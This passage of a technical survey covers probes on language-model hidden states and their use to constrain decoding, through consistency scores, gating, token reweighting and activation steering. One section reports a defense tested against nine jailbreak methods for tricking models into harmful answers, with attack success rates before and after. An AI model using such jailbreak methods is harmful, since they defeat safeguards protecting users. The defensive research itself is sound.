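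The penalties also needed adjustment because the model's raw confidences were mostly close to 0 or 1. Kassner and colleagues rescaled these confidences with settings tuned on separate questions. They make no claim about how the model reasons internally.

### Consistency without commitment

A model that answers "unknown" to every question never contradicts itself. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, measure this problem by asking a model two separate questions: whether the premises prove A, and whether they prove not-A. The probabilities of "yes", p(A) and p(not A), give two scores:

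commitment: c = p(A) + p(not A)

violation: v = max(0, c − 1)

Any model with c at or below 1 has no violation, even if it reasons poorly. Mohammad and Hasan tested four small models on 204 logic problems. They counted a problem as decided if one probability was at least 0.6 and exceeded the other by at least 0.1.

| Model | Average commitment | Problems with a violation | Problems decided | Accuracy |
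|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.70 | 100% | 79% | 34% |
| Phi-2 | 1.16 | 79% | 42% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 46% | 31% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | 6% | 7% | 38% |

Qwen2.5-3B looks the most consistent only because it rarely decides. TinyLlama tends to say "yes" to both questions.

The right level of commitment depends on the problem, although Mohammad and Hasan treat higher as better. If the premises prove or disprove A, one probability should be 1 and the other 0, so c should be 1. If they leave A open, both probabilities should be 0, and so should c. The premises leave A open in 62 of the 204 problems, so a perfect model would average 142/204 = 0.70. Qwen2.5-1.5B comes close to this average but contradicts itself on 46% of the problems, so the average is informative only alongside the violations and the accuracy.

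Salla and colleagues address the same concern by reporting that the share of "unknown" answers stayed at 16–19% with and without their method. This is surprising because, in the version without repair, the program changes a conflicting answer to "unknown". In the second set of figures for DeepSeek-R1, this version raised the share of consistent sets by 30 percentage points. With about five answers per set, at least 6% of all answers must have become "unknown", but the reported share rose only from 18% to 19%.

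### Searching for consistency in hidden states

Consistency can also help to find a probe. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. It needs no labels. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, describe the usual version, which adds "Yes" or "No" to a statement such as "Cats are mammals." The probe gives the two texts scores p⁺ and p⁻ between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

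loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes scores that don't add up to 1. A probe could avoid that penalty by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalizes the lower score for being above 0. This discourages the kind of empty consistency that Mohammad and Hasan found in models' answers. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.25.

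However, properties other than truth also reverse between the two texts. A probe that detects only the final "Yes" or "No" gets a loss of zero. Researchers can remove this shortcut by centring the hidden states separately for each ending, but other shortcuts may remain. The loss also stays low if the probe swaps true and false, so someone has to determine which end of the direction means "true".

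Sadiekh and colleagues examined what happens when the statement itself is reversed. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In some pairs, one statement was the other with "not" added or removed. They trained probes at every layer of 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters and computed a contradiction index:

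CI = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

The index is 0 if the probe fully accepts one statement and rejects the other. The probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Models trained to follow instructions also had lower contradiction scores.

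As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, whereas the index differed by only 0.07 between negated and reworded pairs. About half of both the safe and the harmful statements contained "not", so the probe couldn't separate them just by detecting that word. The result is good evidence that the direction responds to negation, but the direction may reflect approval or tone rather than whether the model treats a statement as true.

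The contradiction scores are not very low. In the larger models, the median was 0.41 even in layers with at least 75% accuracy, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 would score 0.5.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics, each labelled true or false, and tested the probes on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B. A probe that only detects whether two things belong together, such as Paris and France, would fail in this way because it would also accept "Paris is not in France".

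A probe counted as successful if its AUC was above 0.5, which is far too weak a standard for using its readings as constraints. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B also met this standard on statements joined by "and" or "or", and did better with "and" than with "or" on three topics.

### Probe outputs as weighted constraints

Given reliable probes for several related statements, a program could treat the probes' outputs as weighted constraints, much as REFLEX does with a model's answers. Suppose, for example, that probes give A a probability of 0.9, "A implies B" 0.8 and not-B 0.7. Each is more likely true than false, but they can't all be true, because the first two imply B.

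The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), give a cost for dropping each one:

| Dropped statement | Probe output | Cost | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2.20 | A and B are both false |
| A implies B | 0.8 | 1.39 | A is true and B is false |
| not-B | 0.7 | 0.85 | A and B are both true |

The solver drops not-B, which has the lowest weight. Log-odds make sense as weights because, if the probes err independently, minimizing the total weight of the dropped statements selects the most probable combination that is logically possible. Under that assumption, the probability that only not-B is wrong is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216, compared with 0.126 for the implication and 0.056 for A.

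A fourth possibility, in which A and not-B are both wrong, has a probability of 0.024. The four probabilities add up to 0.422, and "A and B" accounts for 0.216 of this, or 51%. The solver would return "A and B" even though the readings make it barely more likely than not.

The example assumes that the probes are *calibrated*, meaning that statements they score at 0.7 are true 70% of the time. Suppose instead that negated statements scored at 0.7 are true 85% of the time. The penalty for dropping not-B should then be 1.73, so a moderate calibration error in one probe is enough to make the solver drop not-B when it should drop the implication.

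Existing probes don't justify that assumption. Sadiekh and colleagues say that their scores are not true probabilities. Bao and colleagues adjusted one probe's scores with Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid to turn scores into probabilities. The probe still rated 80% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions as more likely true than false, though only 55% were correct. Of the answers it rated as more likely true, 64% were correct.

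It is also doubtful that the three readings are independent, because one misleading feature of the prompt could shift them all. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that such probes are sensitive to context, so it may be wrong to combine readings taken after different premises in the same calculation.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, make a similar independence assumption but train the model to be consistent, so they need no solver when it runs. They compute the probability that a rule holds from the model's separate probabilities for the facts:

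P(A implies B) = 1 − p(A) × (1 − p(B))

Training then raises this probability for a list of known rules. With the readings above, p(A) = 0.9 and p(B) = 0.3, so the rule would have a probability of only 0.37.

A program could also adjust all the probabilities slightly instead of dropping a statement. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, measure incoherence as the distance to the nearest set of probabilities that could all be correct together. At most two of the three statements in the example can be true, so their probabilities should total no more than 2, but they total 2.4. If distance is the sum of squared differences, the nearest coherent values are about 0.77, 0.67 and 0.57. All three statements remain more likely than not, and the program has no reason to reject any of them outright.

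Hess and Levine also propose training probes to minimize this distance over many related statements, which would extend contrast-consistent search beyond a statement and its negation. Fewer properties other than truth should satisfy the larger set of logical relations.

### Has anyone connected a solver to hidden states?

No published system appears to read commitments from hidden states and pass them to a solver to check for contradictions. The closest one, described in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs via Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025), does arithmetic. A trained linear map reads two numbers and the type of problem from layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary program computes the result, and a second linear map turns it into a hidden state, which the system averages with the original one.

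On multiplication problems that ask for the last three digits, accuracy rose from 0% to 97.5%, compared with 20% for step-by-step reasoning. The first map misread only 1–2% of digits. When a problem is unlike any type in the training data, the system doesn't change the hidden state, so accuracy on addition stayed at 99.7%. The results show that an exact program can work with values read from a hidden state. But both numbers are in the prompt, so a calculator could have used those directly.

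*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines several readings but doesn't check them for conflicts. It studies an agent that moves around a grid with a key and a door, and trains separate probes for the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Multiplying the probes' outputs gives a probability for each combination of the three. The product alone can't rule out combinations that the rules forbid, but a solver could.

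In both systems, the researchers knew in advance which few values to read, but ordinary text has no predefined list of values. A truth probe is more flexible because it can score any written statement given to the model. However, the hidden state then comes from the model reading that statement, which is closer to asking it a question than to detecting a commitment while it writes. REFLEX gets similar information by asking the model directly, so a version based on hidden states would be worthwhile only if it found conflicts that the model's answers don't reveal.

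## How does a probe guide decoding?

A probe only outputs a number, so a program has to turn it into an action while the model writes. The program can stop or defer when the number crosses a threshold, rank candidate continuations, change the hidden state until the probe's output is within a limit, or estimate whether any continuation can still satisfy the constraint. Researchers built most of these systems to make text less toxic or answers more accurate, so few of them deal with the model's own commitments.

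### Stopping at a threshold

The simplest mechanism is a gate, which triggers an action once the probe's confidence passes a threshold. Scalena et al. and Boppana et al. use gates for early stopping. A program could also use a gate to retry with another prompt or hand the case to a person.

Ashok and May run their probe at the end of the prompt. If it predicts with high confidence which option the model will eventually pick, the program returns that option and the model writes nothing. Otherwise, the model reasons and answers as usual.

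To explain how the threshold is set, they start from conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to decide how confident is confident enough. Suppose there are 19 validation questions. For each one, the program computes

s = 1 − (probability the probe gave to the true label)

and sorts the 19 scores. A new question's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places among them, so it is at or below the 18th smallest with a probability of at least 18/20, or 90%. If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, the program keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3, and the true label is among them at least 90% of the time. In general, with n validation questions and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof requires the new question to come from the same source as the validation questions.

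This guarantee covers a *set* of labels. A question with probabilities of 0.55 for B and 0.35 for C gets the set {B, C}, which a program that must return one answer can't use. The 90% is also an average over all questions, but a gate must be accurate on the questions it doesn't pass on to the model.

In their experiments, Ashok and May use a different rule. They take the lowest threshold at which the probe is right on at least 90% of the validation examples that pass it. This rule targets the right quantity, but the conformal proof doesn't apply to it. If 40 examples pass and the probe is right on 36 of them, the threshold qualifies, yet a probe with a true accuracy of 80% would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Searching through many thresholds makes a lucky result like this more likely. Their rule therefore doesn't support their claim of a provable guarantee.

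On 27 text-classification datasets, the gate reduced the number of times Llama 3.1 8B had to run by 65% on average and by at least 4.7% on every dataset. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average, and the largest loss on any dataset was 1.34 points. Ashok and May explain the rise by noting that the probe tends to mispredict the model's answer when that answer is wrong, so using the probe's prediction instead does little harm.

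They also trained and calibrated probes for multiple-choice and sentiment tasks on every dataset except the one being tested. On average, the gate then saved 81% but lost 2.3 points of accuracy. These averages cover fewer tasks, but we would expect both the larger saving and the larger loss if the threshold were too lenient for new data.

The same gate can also predict other behaviour. On three datasets, it was confident enough to predict whether the model would refuse to answer on 15%, 44% and 83% of prompts, and over 90% of these predictions were right. The 83% comes from a dataset that mixes malicious and harmless requests, which a classifier that reads only the text might also separate. Predicting whether the model would break a required JSON format was harder. Accuracy fell as low as 84%, below the 90% target, and on one of the three datasets the probe was never confident enough to predict.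 A grammar mask would prevent JSON format errors without any prediction.

### Reweighting candidate tokens

A program can also let the model continue but change which continuation it picks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate x, given that the finished text will satisfy the constraint, is

P(x | text, constraint) ∝ P(x | text) × P(constraint | text, x)

The model supplies each candidate's probability, and a probe can estimate the probability that the constraint will hold if that candidate is chosen. Suppose the model gives two candidates probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the probe estimates that the constraint will hold with probability 0.2 after the first and 0.9 after the second. Multiplying the two probabilities for each candidate gives 0.12 and 0.36. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.48, gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the second candidate is now more likely than the first.

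If the estimates were exact, this procedure would be equivalent to sampling many texts from the model and keeping only those that satisfy the constraint. A classifier's estimates are approximate, so this equivalence isn't guaranteed.

Steering decoding with a trained model is older than most work on hidden-state probes for reasoning. GeDi (2020) and FUDGE (2021) reweighted tokens using trained models that scored unfinished text. PPLM (2019) used a classifier's gradient to change the hidden states. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts GeDi's running time at two to three times the plain model's, and PPLM's at 40 times.

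A hidden-state probe can score a candidate token only after the model has processed that token and produced a hidden state for it, so scoring a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 100,000 model evaluations for every token written. Programs that use probes this way therefore compare a few candidates, usually whole reasoning steps or whole solutions.

### Ranking reasoning steps and solutions

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N solutions and a program returns the one with the highest score. In beam search, the program scores unfinished solutions after each step and keeps only the best ones for the model to continue. The scores often come from a process reward model, a separate language model trained to judge reasoning steps. *ReProbe* (2025) points out that these reward models typically have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and often work poorly outside the subject they were trained on.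 It replaces them with small probes on the hidden states of the model that writes the solution.

A program can score a whole solution by its lowest step score, because a single bad step can ruin a solution. If one solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 and another's score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the program picks the second.

Several systems from 2026 follow this pattern:

- *HSRM* (2026) records the hidden states at the ends of reasoning steps, which it finds from line breaks, and gives each of the N solutions one score. The model has already computed these states, so it doesn't have to run again.
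- *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) describes a scorer that reads the last-layer state before each blank line and takes all earlier steps into account. Its training labels record only whether the final answer was correct. Looking at the whole history should help it catch a step that is plausible by itself but doesn't fit what came before.
- *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) trains separate verifiers for whether a step is correct and for how the reasoning will continue. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels by marking the first wrong step in each solution.

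Earlier evidence suggests that such scores should work. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) averaged the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B over each solution to a mathematics problem and reduced the average to 50 numbers. From these numbers, a linear classifier predicted whether the solution was correct with about 80% accuracy at every layer.

But as with David's probe for success on mathematics problems, much of this accuracy could come from detecting how difficult each problem is. This wouldn't help with best-of-N sampling, where all N solutions are to the same problem. A better test is how often the probe ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one for the same problem.

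Ranking also can't produce anything that isn't among the candidates. If all N solutions violate the constraint, the program returns one that violates it.

### The smallest change to a hidden state

A program can also change the hidden state so that the model produces different continuations, instead of choosing between continuations. The steering experiments in earlier sections added a vector of fixed strength. With a linear probe, the program can calculate the strength needed.

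Suppose the probe's score w·h + b is above a limit c. We want the shortest vector v that satisfies

w·(h + v) + b ≤ c

Any v has a part that points along w and a part at a right angle to it. The right-angled part makes v longer without changing the score, so the shortest v has none and can be written as λw. The score then changes by λ(w·w), and we need it to land exactly on c:

v = [(c − w·h − b) / (w·w)] w

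If the score is already at or below c, then v is zero.

The toy probe from the first section has w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so the state h = (2, 1) scores 5. With a limit of 0, λ is (0 − 5)/25 = −0.2, so v = (−0.6, −0.8). The new state is (1.4, 0.2), which scores 3×1.4 + 4×0.2 − 5 = 0, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.993 to 0.5. To lower the probability to 0.1, the limit has to be log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. Then v is about (−0.86, −1.15), which is 44% longer than with a limit of 0.

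### A guarantee about the probe's score

*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) introduces LiSeCo, which applies this formula at every layer. LiSeCo uses one toxicity probe per layer, trained on 30,000 labelled online comments. As the model writes, LiSeCo checks each layer's state and makes the smallest change that brings the predicted probability of toxicity down to a limit p.

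The best solution would minimize the total change across all layers, but a change at one layer affects all later ones in complicated ways. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately. The total change may then be larger than necessary, but the formula guarantees that every layer's probe output is at or below p.

The guarantee applies to the probe's score. It would also limit how often the text is toxic if, among the altered states that score 0.1, no more than 10% led to toxic text. The derivation doesn't ensure this, because the probes were trained on human-written comments and the program then alters the model's states to give them acceptable probe scores.

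Cheng and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using a separate classifier to judge the finished text. The probe scores stayed below the limit p by design. Lower limits led to less toxic text, and at p = 0.01 the method did about as well with Llama as instruction training. But the share of texts the classifier judged toxic stayed within the limit only for Mistral. The probe and the classifier agreed best in that model, with a correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.20 in Llama and 0.06 in Pythia. The main comparison covers only 25 to 37 texts per model, so the exact shares are uncertain. The method adds only about 8–17% to the time per token.

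### Steering only when it helps

*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in a method called MERA but chooses the limit differently. Its probes predict the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. The program then shifts the hidden state until the predicted error is at or below the limit.

To find that limit, they try ten values on a set of labelled calibration questions and measure how much each one changes the model's accuracy. A value qualifies only if the improvement exceeds

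√(log(2K/δ) / (2N))

where K is the number of values tried, N is the number of calibration questions and δ is the accepted probability of a mistaken choice. The more values they try, the larger the improvement has to be, which guards against the kind of luck described above for the gate. With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and 250 questions, accuracy has to rise by more than 12 percentage points. If no value qualifies, the program doesn't steer at all.

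MERA's guarantee is more useful than LiSeCo's because it concerns the accuracy of the model's answers. A misleading probe can make MERA useless, but steering should then fail the accuracy test. The guarantee covers only average accuracy on questions like those used for calibration, so steering can still make individual answers worse.

The margin also seems too small. The formula is Hoeffding's bound for quantities that vary over a range of 1. Steering can change an answer's correctness by −1, 0 or 1, a range of 2, so the required margin would be twice as large.

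Hedström and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on five tasks. They read each model's answer in two ways, from the end of the prompt and from the text it wrote, which gives 12 results per task. They report the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. For example, a rise from 60% to 80% accuracy gains 20 of the possible 40 points and scores 0.50.

| Task | Better | Unchanged | Worse | Best score |
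|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Spam detection | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| MMLU, high school | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.33 |
| MMLU, professional | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Both losses were tiny, at −0.01. Steering at a fixed strength with an ordinary classification probe was far less predictable, with scores ranging from 0.88 down to −1.00, where −1.00 means that no answer was right any more. MERA mostly avoids harm, but partly by not steering, especially on the harder questions.

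### Several limits at once

A text usually has to satisfy more than one constraint. Each linear constraint allows the states in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The states that satisfy all the constraints form a region with flat sides, called a polytope.

Changing a hidden state to meet one condition can make it violate another. Suppose the toy state (2, 1) must be changed so that it scores at most 0 on the probe and its second number stays at least 0.5. The smallest change that meets the probe condition gives (1.4, 0.2), which violates the second condition. The nearest state that meets both is (1, 0.5).

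Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn such a region from examples labelled only safe or unsafe. A small trained network first converts the hidden state h into features z. A text counts as safe if

φ_k·z ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K

where each direction φ_k and limit ξ_k defines one side of the region. During training, a safe example has to satisfy all K limits with some margin, while an unsafe one has to violate at least one. Nobody tells the program what each side should detect, but some sides specialized. One responded mainly to descriptions of kidnapping and another mainly to bullying.

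If the model's state falls outside the region, the program searches for a small change that moves it back in. No simple formula gives this change because the features aren't a linear function of the hidden state, so Chen and colleagues take a few steps of an approximate search. Even the limits may not hold exactly afterwards, and the method has no formal guarantee.

They tested it against nine methods for tricking a model into giving harmful answers. They reserved one method for testing and included examples from the three most effective of the others in the training data.

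| Model | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Scores on ordinary MMLU questions barely changed. But Ministral often wrote incoherent text under attack, and an incoherent reply counts as a failed attack, so its attack success rate partly reflects broken output. The learned features also mattered a lot for Ministral, since attacks succeeded about half the time without them.

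Chen and colleagues also steered with an ordinary neural network of the same size. On Llama 2 it classified examples better than the polytope (97% against 91%) but defended the model less well. Recognizing unsafe states well is evidently not enough to steer the model away from them effectively.

A polytope and the solver from the previous section both combine several constraints, but a polytope can't replace the solver because it only keeps each probe's score within its limit. Suppose three probes read A, "A implies B" and not-B, and none of their directions is a linear combination of the others. Some hidden state will always score high on all three, although the statements can't all be true.

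### Planning the change across layers

LiSeCo corrects each layer without accounting for the effect on the next. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) argue in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* that this makes the corrections larger than necessary. They found that each layer responds roughly linearly to small changes, and that this response is similar across prompts. This lets them calculate in advance how a correction at one layer will affect later layers, using the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering.

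A-LQR takes the difference between the average hidden states for wanted and unwanted text and sets a target for how far each state should lie in that direction. It then moves the states toward their targets without pushing them too hard. Separate experiments used it to steer toward low toxicity and toward truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The truthfulness score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by refusing to answer.

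| Model | Toxic texts | Truthfulness score | MMLU when steered for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.2% → 0.2% | 49 → 68 | 52% → 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.1% → 0.1% | 46 → 64 | 65% → 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3% → 0.1% | 53 → 76 | 79% → 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.7% → 0.2% | 55 → 85 | 83% → 75% |

The models that gained the most truthfulness also lost the most on MMLU, so pushing the hidden states affected more than the intended property. Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the states can miss their targets. Like LiSeCo's guarantee, the bound covers where the hidden states lie, not the meaning of the text. It also depends on how nonlinear each layer is, which they had to estimate from samples.

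When the probe isn't linear, a program can search for the change step by step. Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, trained a small neural network to recognize hidden states from texts that contain step-by-step reasoning. If a state scores below 0.5, the program repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the score, with a penalty for moving far from the original, until the score passes 0.9 or the program reaches 200 steps. On school mathematics problems, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 11% to 17% and Gemma 7B's from 22% to 29%. Running up to 200 steps for a single token takes more computation than LiSeCo's one calculation.

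In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) question whether a probe should choose the direction in which to move the hidden state, since its learned boundary may not match how the model uses the information. They instead use the direction that most increases the model's own score for a wanted token relative to an unwanted one, such as "are" over "is". At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. The method avoids the mismatch, but someone must specify which tokens to favour. That is hard for a requirement like "the car has to be at the car wash", though easy when the goal is to favour "B" over "C".

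### Looking ahead to the rest of the text

Reweighting requires the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint, which depends on every possible continuation. There are too many continuations to sum over with a language model, but a much simpler model makes the sum feasible.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues use a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a fixed number of situations, called latent states. (These are unrelated to the language model's hidden states.) Each latent state has its own probabilities for the next token and for the next latent state. The future depends only on the current latent state z, so the program can calculate the chance of satisfying the constraint from each one in advance:

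P(constraint | text) = Σ_z P(z | text) × P(constraint | z)

The LTLA method uses a linear layer, much like a probe, to estimate P(z | text) from the language model's last hidden state. It trains the simple model to imitate the language model's continuations.

In an invented example with two latent states, the text must still mention a chair. The chance that it will is 0.9 from latent state 1 and 0.2 from latent state 2. If the next word is "wooden", latent state 1 has a probability of 0.7, so the chance is 0.7×0.9 + 0.3×0.2 = 0.69. If it is "quickly", latent state 1 has a probability of 0.1, and the chance is 0.27. If the language model gives "quickly" a probability of 0.7 and "wooden" 0.3, reweighting by these chances changes them to 0.48 and 0.52, making "wooden" slightly more likely.

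LTLA updates the latent states for each candidate word with a single step of the simple model, so the language model doesn't have to run on every candidate. Generating text takes 1.14 times as long as with the language model alone.

When GPT-2 Large, an older and fairly small model, had to write sentences containing given words, LTLA included all of the words every time, while FUDGE did so in 47% of cases. LTLA can guarantee this because the constraint applies to the text itself and has an exact definition that a small program can check. The program tracks which words have appeared, and LTLA assigns zero probability to any continuation that can no longer include the rest.

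An ordinary hidden Markov model without access to the hidden state also included every word, so the hidden state doesn't account for the 100%. It does improve the sentences, raising BLEU-4, a standard measure of similarity to human-written ones, from 0.290 to 0.321. Its contribution is limited because all the simple model's information about the earlier text has to pass through its latent state, which can carry at most 10 bits with 1,024 latent states.

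LTLA can also steer away from toxic text by using a simple toxicity classifier to judge possible continuations. Yidou-Weng and colleagues report that this reduced average toxicity from 0.254 to 0.015. An ordinary hidden Markov model reached 0.016, so nearly all of the improvement comes from looking ahead rather than from the hidden state. The label "average" is doubtful, because the same table gives FUDGE an average of 0.371 and a maximum of 0.302, which is impossible if both headings are right. LTLA can guarantee that required words appear, but not that a text is harmless, because the result depends on how well the classifier recognizes toxicity.

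### Looking ahead with a judge of finished text

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, look ahead without using the language model's hidden states. Their method, SConE, relies on a verifier, a separate classifier that scores a complete text for a property such as toxicity. For each of the most likely next tokens, it works as follows:

1. A smaller model that fills in missing words drafts a rough continuation, s.
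2. The verifier scores the draft, and the program computes how that score would change if the words changed slightly.
3. The program uses this to estimate the average score of many similar continuations without generating them.
4. The estimate reweights the token's probability.

The estimate in the third step is

score(s) + gradient · (average word vector of similar texts − average word vector of s)

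It assumes that the verifier's score changes linearly near the draft s, so it becomes less reliable for texts that differ a lot from s.

Ahmed and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B continue 400 prompts ten times each. Without control, 37% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Using the verifier to choose the best of several samples reduced that share to 2.8%, and SConE reduced it to 0.25%. With a small model trained on film reviews, SConE raised the average score for positive sentiment from 57 to 93 out of 100.

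The same verifier steered and graded the text, so these results show that SConE is good at satisfying that verifier. A different judge might rate more of the texts as toxic, as happened with LiSeCo. Like LTLA when it controls toxicity, SConE estimates the chance that the text will meet the constraint but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Whose constraints do these systems enforce?

None of these systems reads a commitment from the model and then constrains decoding to match it. Almost all of their constraints come from outside the model. LiSeCo, SConE and the polytope method enforce low toxicity, a chosen sentiment or topic, or safety. LTLA enforces required words or low toxicity. MERA and the systems that rank reasoning steps are designed to produce correct answers, which may differ from the answer the model has committed to. Only Ashok and May's gate acts on what the model is going to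 do, and it returns the predicted answer without making any later text agree with it.

The same mechanisms could constrain decoding to match a commitment read from the model's hidden states. The simplest uses, described in the first section, include flagging a draft that concludes C after a probe has predicted B. A program could also run the probe after each candidate sentence and give more weight to those after which B remains the likely answer.

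Moving the hidden state is the riskiest of the four for this purpose. The formula would give the smallest push that keeps the probe's score for B above a limit, so the probe would indicate B whatever the model had computed. The program could then no longer use the same probe at that layer to check whether the model had changed its answer.

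## When does constraining by a probe fail?

Researchers train a probe on hidden states that the model produces in normal use, and test it on held-out states of the same kind. A program that uses the probe as a constraint changes the states, picks outputs because the probe scores them highly, or applies the probe a hundred times in one text. A probe that does well on the held-out states can still fail in each of these uses.

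### Errors that a probe could detect but steering could not fix

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. About 31% of its wrong answers were to questions it got right in at least six of the ten attempts. Liu calls these errors "overthinking". They should be the easiest to correct, because the model can evidently answer the questions.

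A probe on the last token of the finished response distinguished these errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Another such probe distinguished them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, which is less impressive because always guessing "other" gives 66.7%.

Liu then tried to correct the model's answers to 1,273 new questions by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states. Liu tested 29 versions of this method, varying the vector, the layers it was added to and its strength.

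| Intervention | Versions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from wrong to correct answers, shared by all kinds of error | 1 | −12.1 |
| Separate direction for each kind of error | 2 | −0.2 to +0.2 |
| Probe weights | 9 | −3.8 to +1.5 |
| Three or five layers at once | 2 | −1.6 to +0.2 |
| Directions found at the end of the prompt | 4 | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Combinations of up to five directions | 11 | −6.2 to +1.8 |

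Seven of the 29 versions clearly lowered accuracy, by 3.0 to 12.1 points, and none of the others clearly changed it, although the abstract says that all 29 had roughly no effect. Steering changed 38–56% of answers in the versions that Liu examined more closely, but it often pushed them towards one option letter. The probe's confidence was also unrelated to whether steering helped on a given question (r = −0.002), so a program couldn't use it to decide which questions to steer.

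Liu attributes the failure to overlap between the direction for these errors and computation the model needs. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had little effect. Liu contrasts this direction with the one for refusing a request, which did steer the model and had almost no overlap with the shared error direction. But two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions also have almost no overlap, so the contrast doesn't show what makes a direction steerable.

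Constraining by a probe may fail simply because detecting an error doesn't supply the correct answer. If a question has five options and the probe flags the chosen one as wrong, four remain. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), asking a model to revise the answers that a probe had flagged lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even when the flags were always right, accuracy rose by only 1 point. Vankadar (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found that medical hallucinations were easy to detect from a model's neurons but hard to correct by steering those neurons.

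Detection is enough when a program only has to decide whether to trust an answer. Liu trained a probe to predict whether the finished answer was correct. Its AUC on the test questions was low, at 0.61, but the best of five simple uncertainty measures reached only 0.57. Keeping the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy from about 67% to 72%.

The negative result covers only fixed linear pushes in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. Each test was too small to rule out a gain of about two points. Liu argues that 29 results near zero make such a gain extremely unlikely, but the tests are far from independent because they share a model and a set of questions. A small trained network, which could adapt its push to each state, raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct answers wrong. This gain needs replication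 because accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

### The best direction for detecting is not the best for steering

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 higher on average when the answer is "yes", and the second has the same average for both answers. Both vary with something irrelevant, such as the style of the text. For a given answer, each has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If the numbers are normally distributed, a probe that uses only the first has an AUC of 0.76. The best linear probe subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first, which cancels most of the irrelevant variation and raises the AUC to 0.95.

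But pushing a state along this probe's direction, (1, −0.9), lowers the second number, which is unrelated to the answer. It also moves the two numbers apart, although they normally rise and fall together. The difference between the average "yes" and "no" states, (1, 0), is a worse detector, but pushing along it changes only the number that differs between the two answers.

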